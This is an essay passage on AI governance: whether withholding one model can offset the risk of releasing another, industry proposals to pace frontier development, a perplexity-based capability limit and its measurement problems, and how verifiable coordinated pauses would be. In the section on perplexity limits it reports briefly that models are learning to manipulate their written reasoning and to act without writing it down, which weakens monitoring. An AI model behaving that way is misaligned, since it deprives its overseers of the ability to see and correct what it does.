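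It seems acceptable for a chemical company to start a new process if it removes an equally dangerous tank from the same site, because the neighbours are no worse off. But a drunk driver can't justify the journey by paying for a safer road junction in another town, even if the payment saves more lives than the journey endangers. The people on the driver's route bear an extra risk and get nothing in return.

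Offsetting suits carbon dioxide unusually well because a tonne has much the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Climate Matters* (2012) that people who fully offset their emissions avoid doing harm, because they add no gas to the atmosphere overall. AI risks are less interchangeable. Withholding a model that could help thieves attack banks does not protect hospital patients whom another model puts at risk. A risk to everyone, such as a loss of control over AI that could kill most people, is closer to the carbon case because the same people would benefit from the restraint and bear the new risk.

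Even then, withholding a model may not be an offset. The chemical company removed a tank that was already endangering its neighbours, but a developer that withholds one model and releases another adds the second model's risk without reducing any existing risk. By contrast, Anthropic's $4 million donation to open-source security groups could reduce a danger that already existed.

If releasing the first model would have put people in serious danger without a good enough reason, the company already had a moral duty to withhold it. A defender of offsetting could reply that the company had a legal right to release the model, so the public gained something it could not have demanded in court. But legal permission doesn't remove the moral duty. Someone who resists the temptation to rob ten shops has not earned the right to rob one. Likewise, meeting this duty earns the company no credit to offset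 other harm, however much harm it avoided.

If the release would have been acceptable and the company held back anyway, it might deserve praise, or more trust in its next decision. But it would still need a separate justification for imposing a new risk, because the people at risk never agreed to let it trade one risk for another. Someone who cares only about total risk could still accept the trade if the total ended up no higher than before. But the total would be lower if the company held back both times, so even on that view the benefits of the second model have to justify its release.

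### Agreements to slow down together

Displacement depends on competitors who remain free to respond. Suppose competitors would replace 60 percent of the risk that one company removes, but those responsible for three-quarters of that replacement agree to hold back too. If the rest don't expand further, the displacement rate falls to 15 percent. An agreement also weakens the excuse that someone else will do it, because fewer companies remain who could.

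In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. Fortune (2026) quotes the letter's claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for a change of pace at the time, as Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out.

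AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean influencing when developers build AI above a given capability level in a country or worldwide. Verifying pacing would require a shared capability test and a way to detect large unreported training runs. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended using official talks with China to prepare verification measures (IFP, 2026). The US and China have since taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, but a hotline can't detect secret training runs. The international system the signatories wanted does not yet exist.

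Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

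Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them with the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. To confirm that a company has stopped training, an evaluator needs to see all of its computing clusters.

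The second step faces a legal obstacle. Competitors who agree to delay their products may break competition law, and UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Such agreements warrant legal scrutiny because a pause that reduces risk can also protect the leading companies from challengers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. In November, Amodei asked for legislation, which would make a private agreement unnecessary, but Congress has not passed such a law.

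### A common limit on prediction

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also concluded by September that companies needed shared rules. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI would unilaterally withhold further scaling if necessary, but he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

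On 22 November, Pachocki proposed limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, the limits would depend partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is:

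(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If the probability rises to one half, perplexity falls to 2, so lower perplexity means better predictions.

According to UA.News, Pachocki acknowledged that laboratories calculate the measure differently, which makes their results hard to compare. This is partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the same passage a total probability of 2^−200. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a perplexity of 4, while one that splits it into 200 has a perplexity of 2, even though both predicted the passage equally well. Inspectors would therefore have to use the same text for every model and count per character instead of per token. They would also have to keep the text secret, because a model could have memorised anything public.

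Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at completing tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A company could stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became more dangerous, which is a reason for Pachocki's plan to include other measurements.

Someone would also have to judge whether monitoring was good enough to raise the limit. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out before they answer. In September, Pachocki wrote that this method was becoming less dependable as models learned to manipulate their reasoning and to do more without writing it down. The condition for raising the limit could therefore become harder to meet.

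Sam Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki had not specified a first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of capability levels, each with safeguards a company must have in place before moving up. UA.News notes that they did not say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

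### Promises that depend on competitors

A company can also promise to slow down on the condition that others do. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a promise protects the company from falling behind, but it may never take effect. If three companies each promise to pause once the other two have paused, all three can keep training forever without breaking their word. To avoid this, they need a common starting date or an event that triggers every pause at once.

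Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer pause certain work when its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be notified and would pause related work too, and nobody would resume until the necessary safeguards were in place. The shared pause would reduce the disadvantage of finding a problem first. It would also give a company a reason to avoid tests that its model might fail, so outsiders would have to choose and run them.

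The more a company could gain by cheating, the better the inspections must be. Suppose a company would gain 10 units from a secret training run if it went undetected, but would lose 15 if inspectors caught it and the others went back to racing. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 40 percent. If the gain rises to 60, the chance must be at least 80 percent to deter cheating. A promise that holds for ordinary models could therefore fail when a company thinks it is close to a decisive breakthrough.

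Anthropic's delay shows how little competitors can currently confirm. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a developer's sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside will see the day training starts. But Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October. False statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so this is better evidence than an essay alone. A competitor deciding whether to match the delay would still need to know which work had stopped, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.
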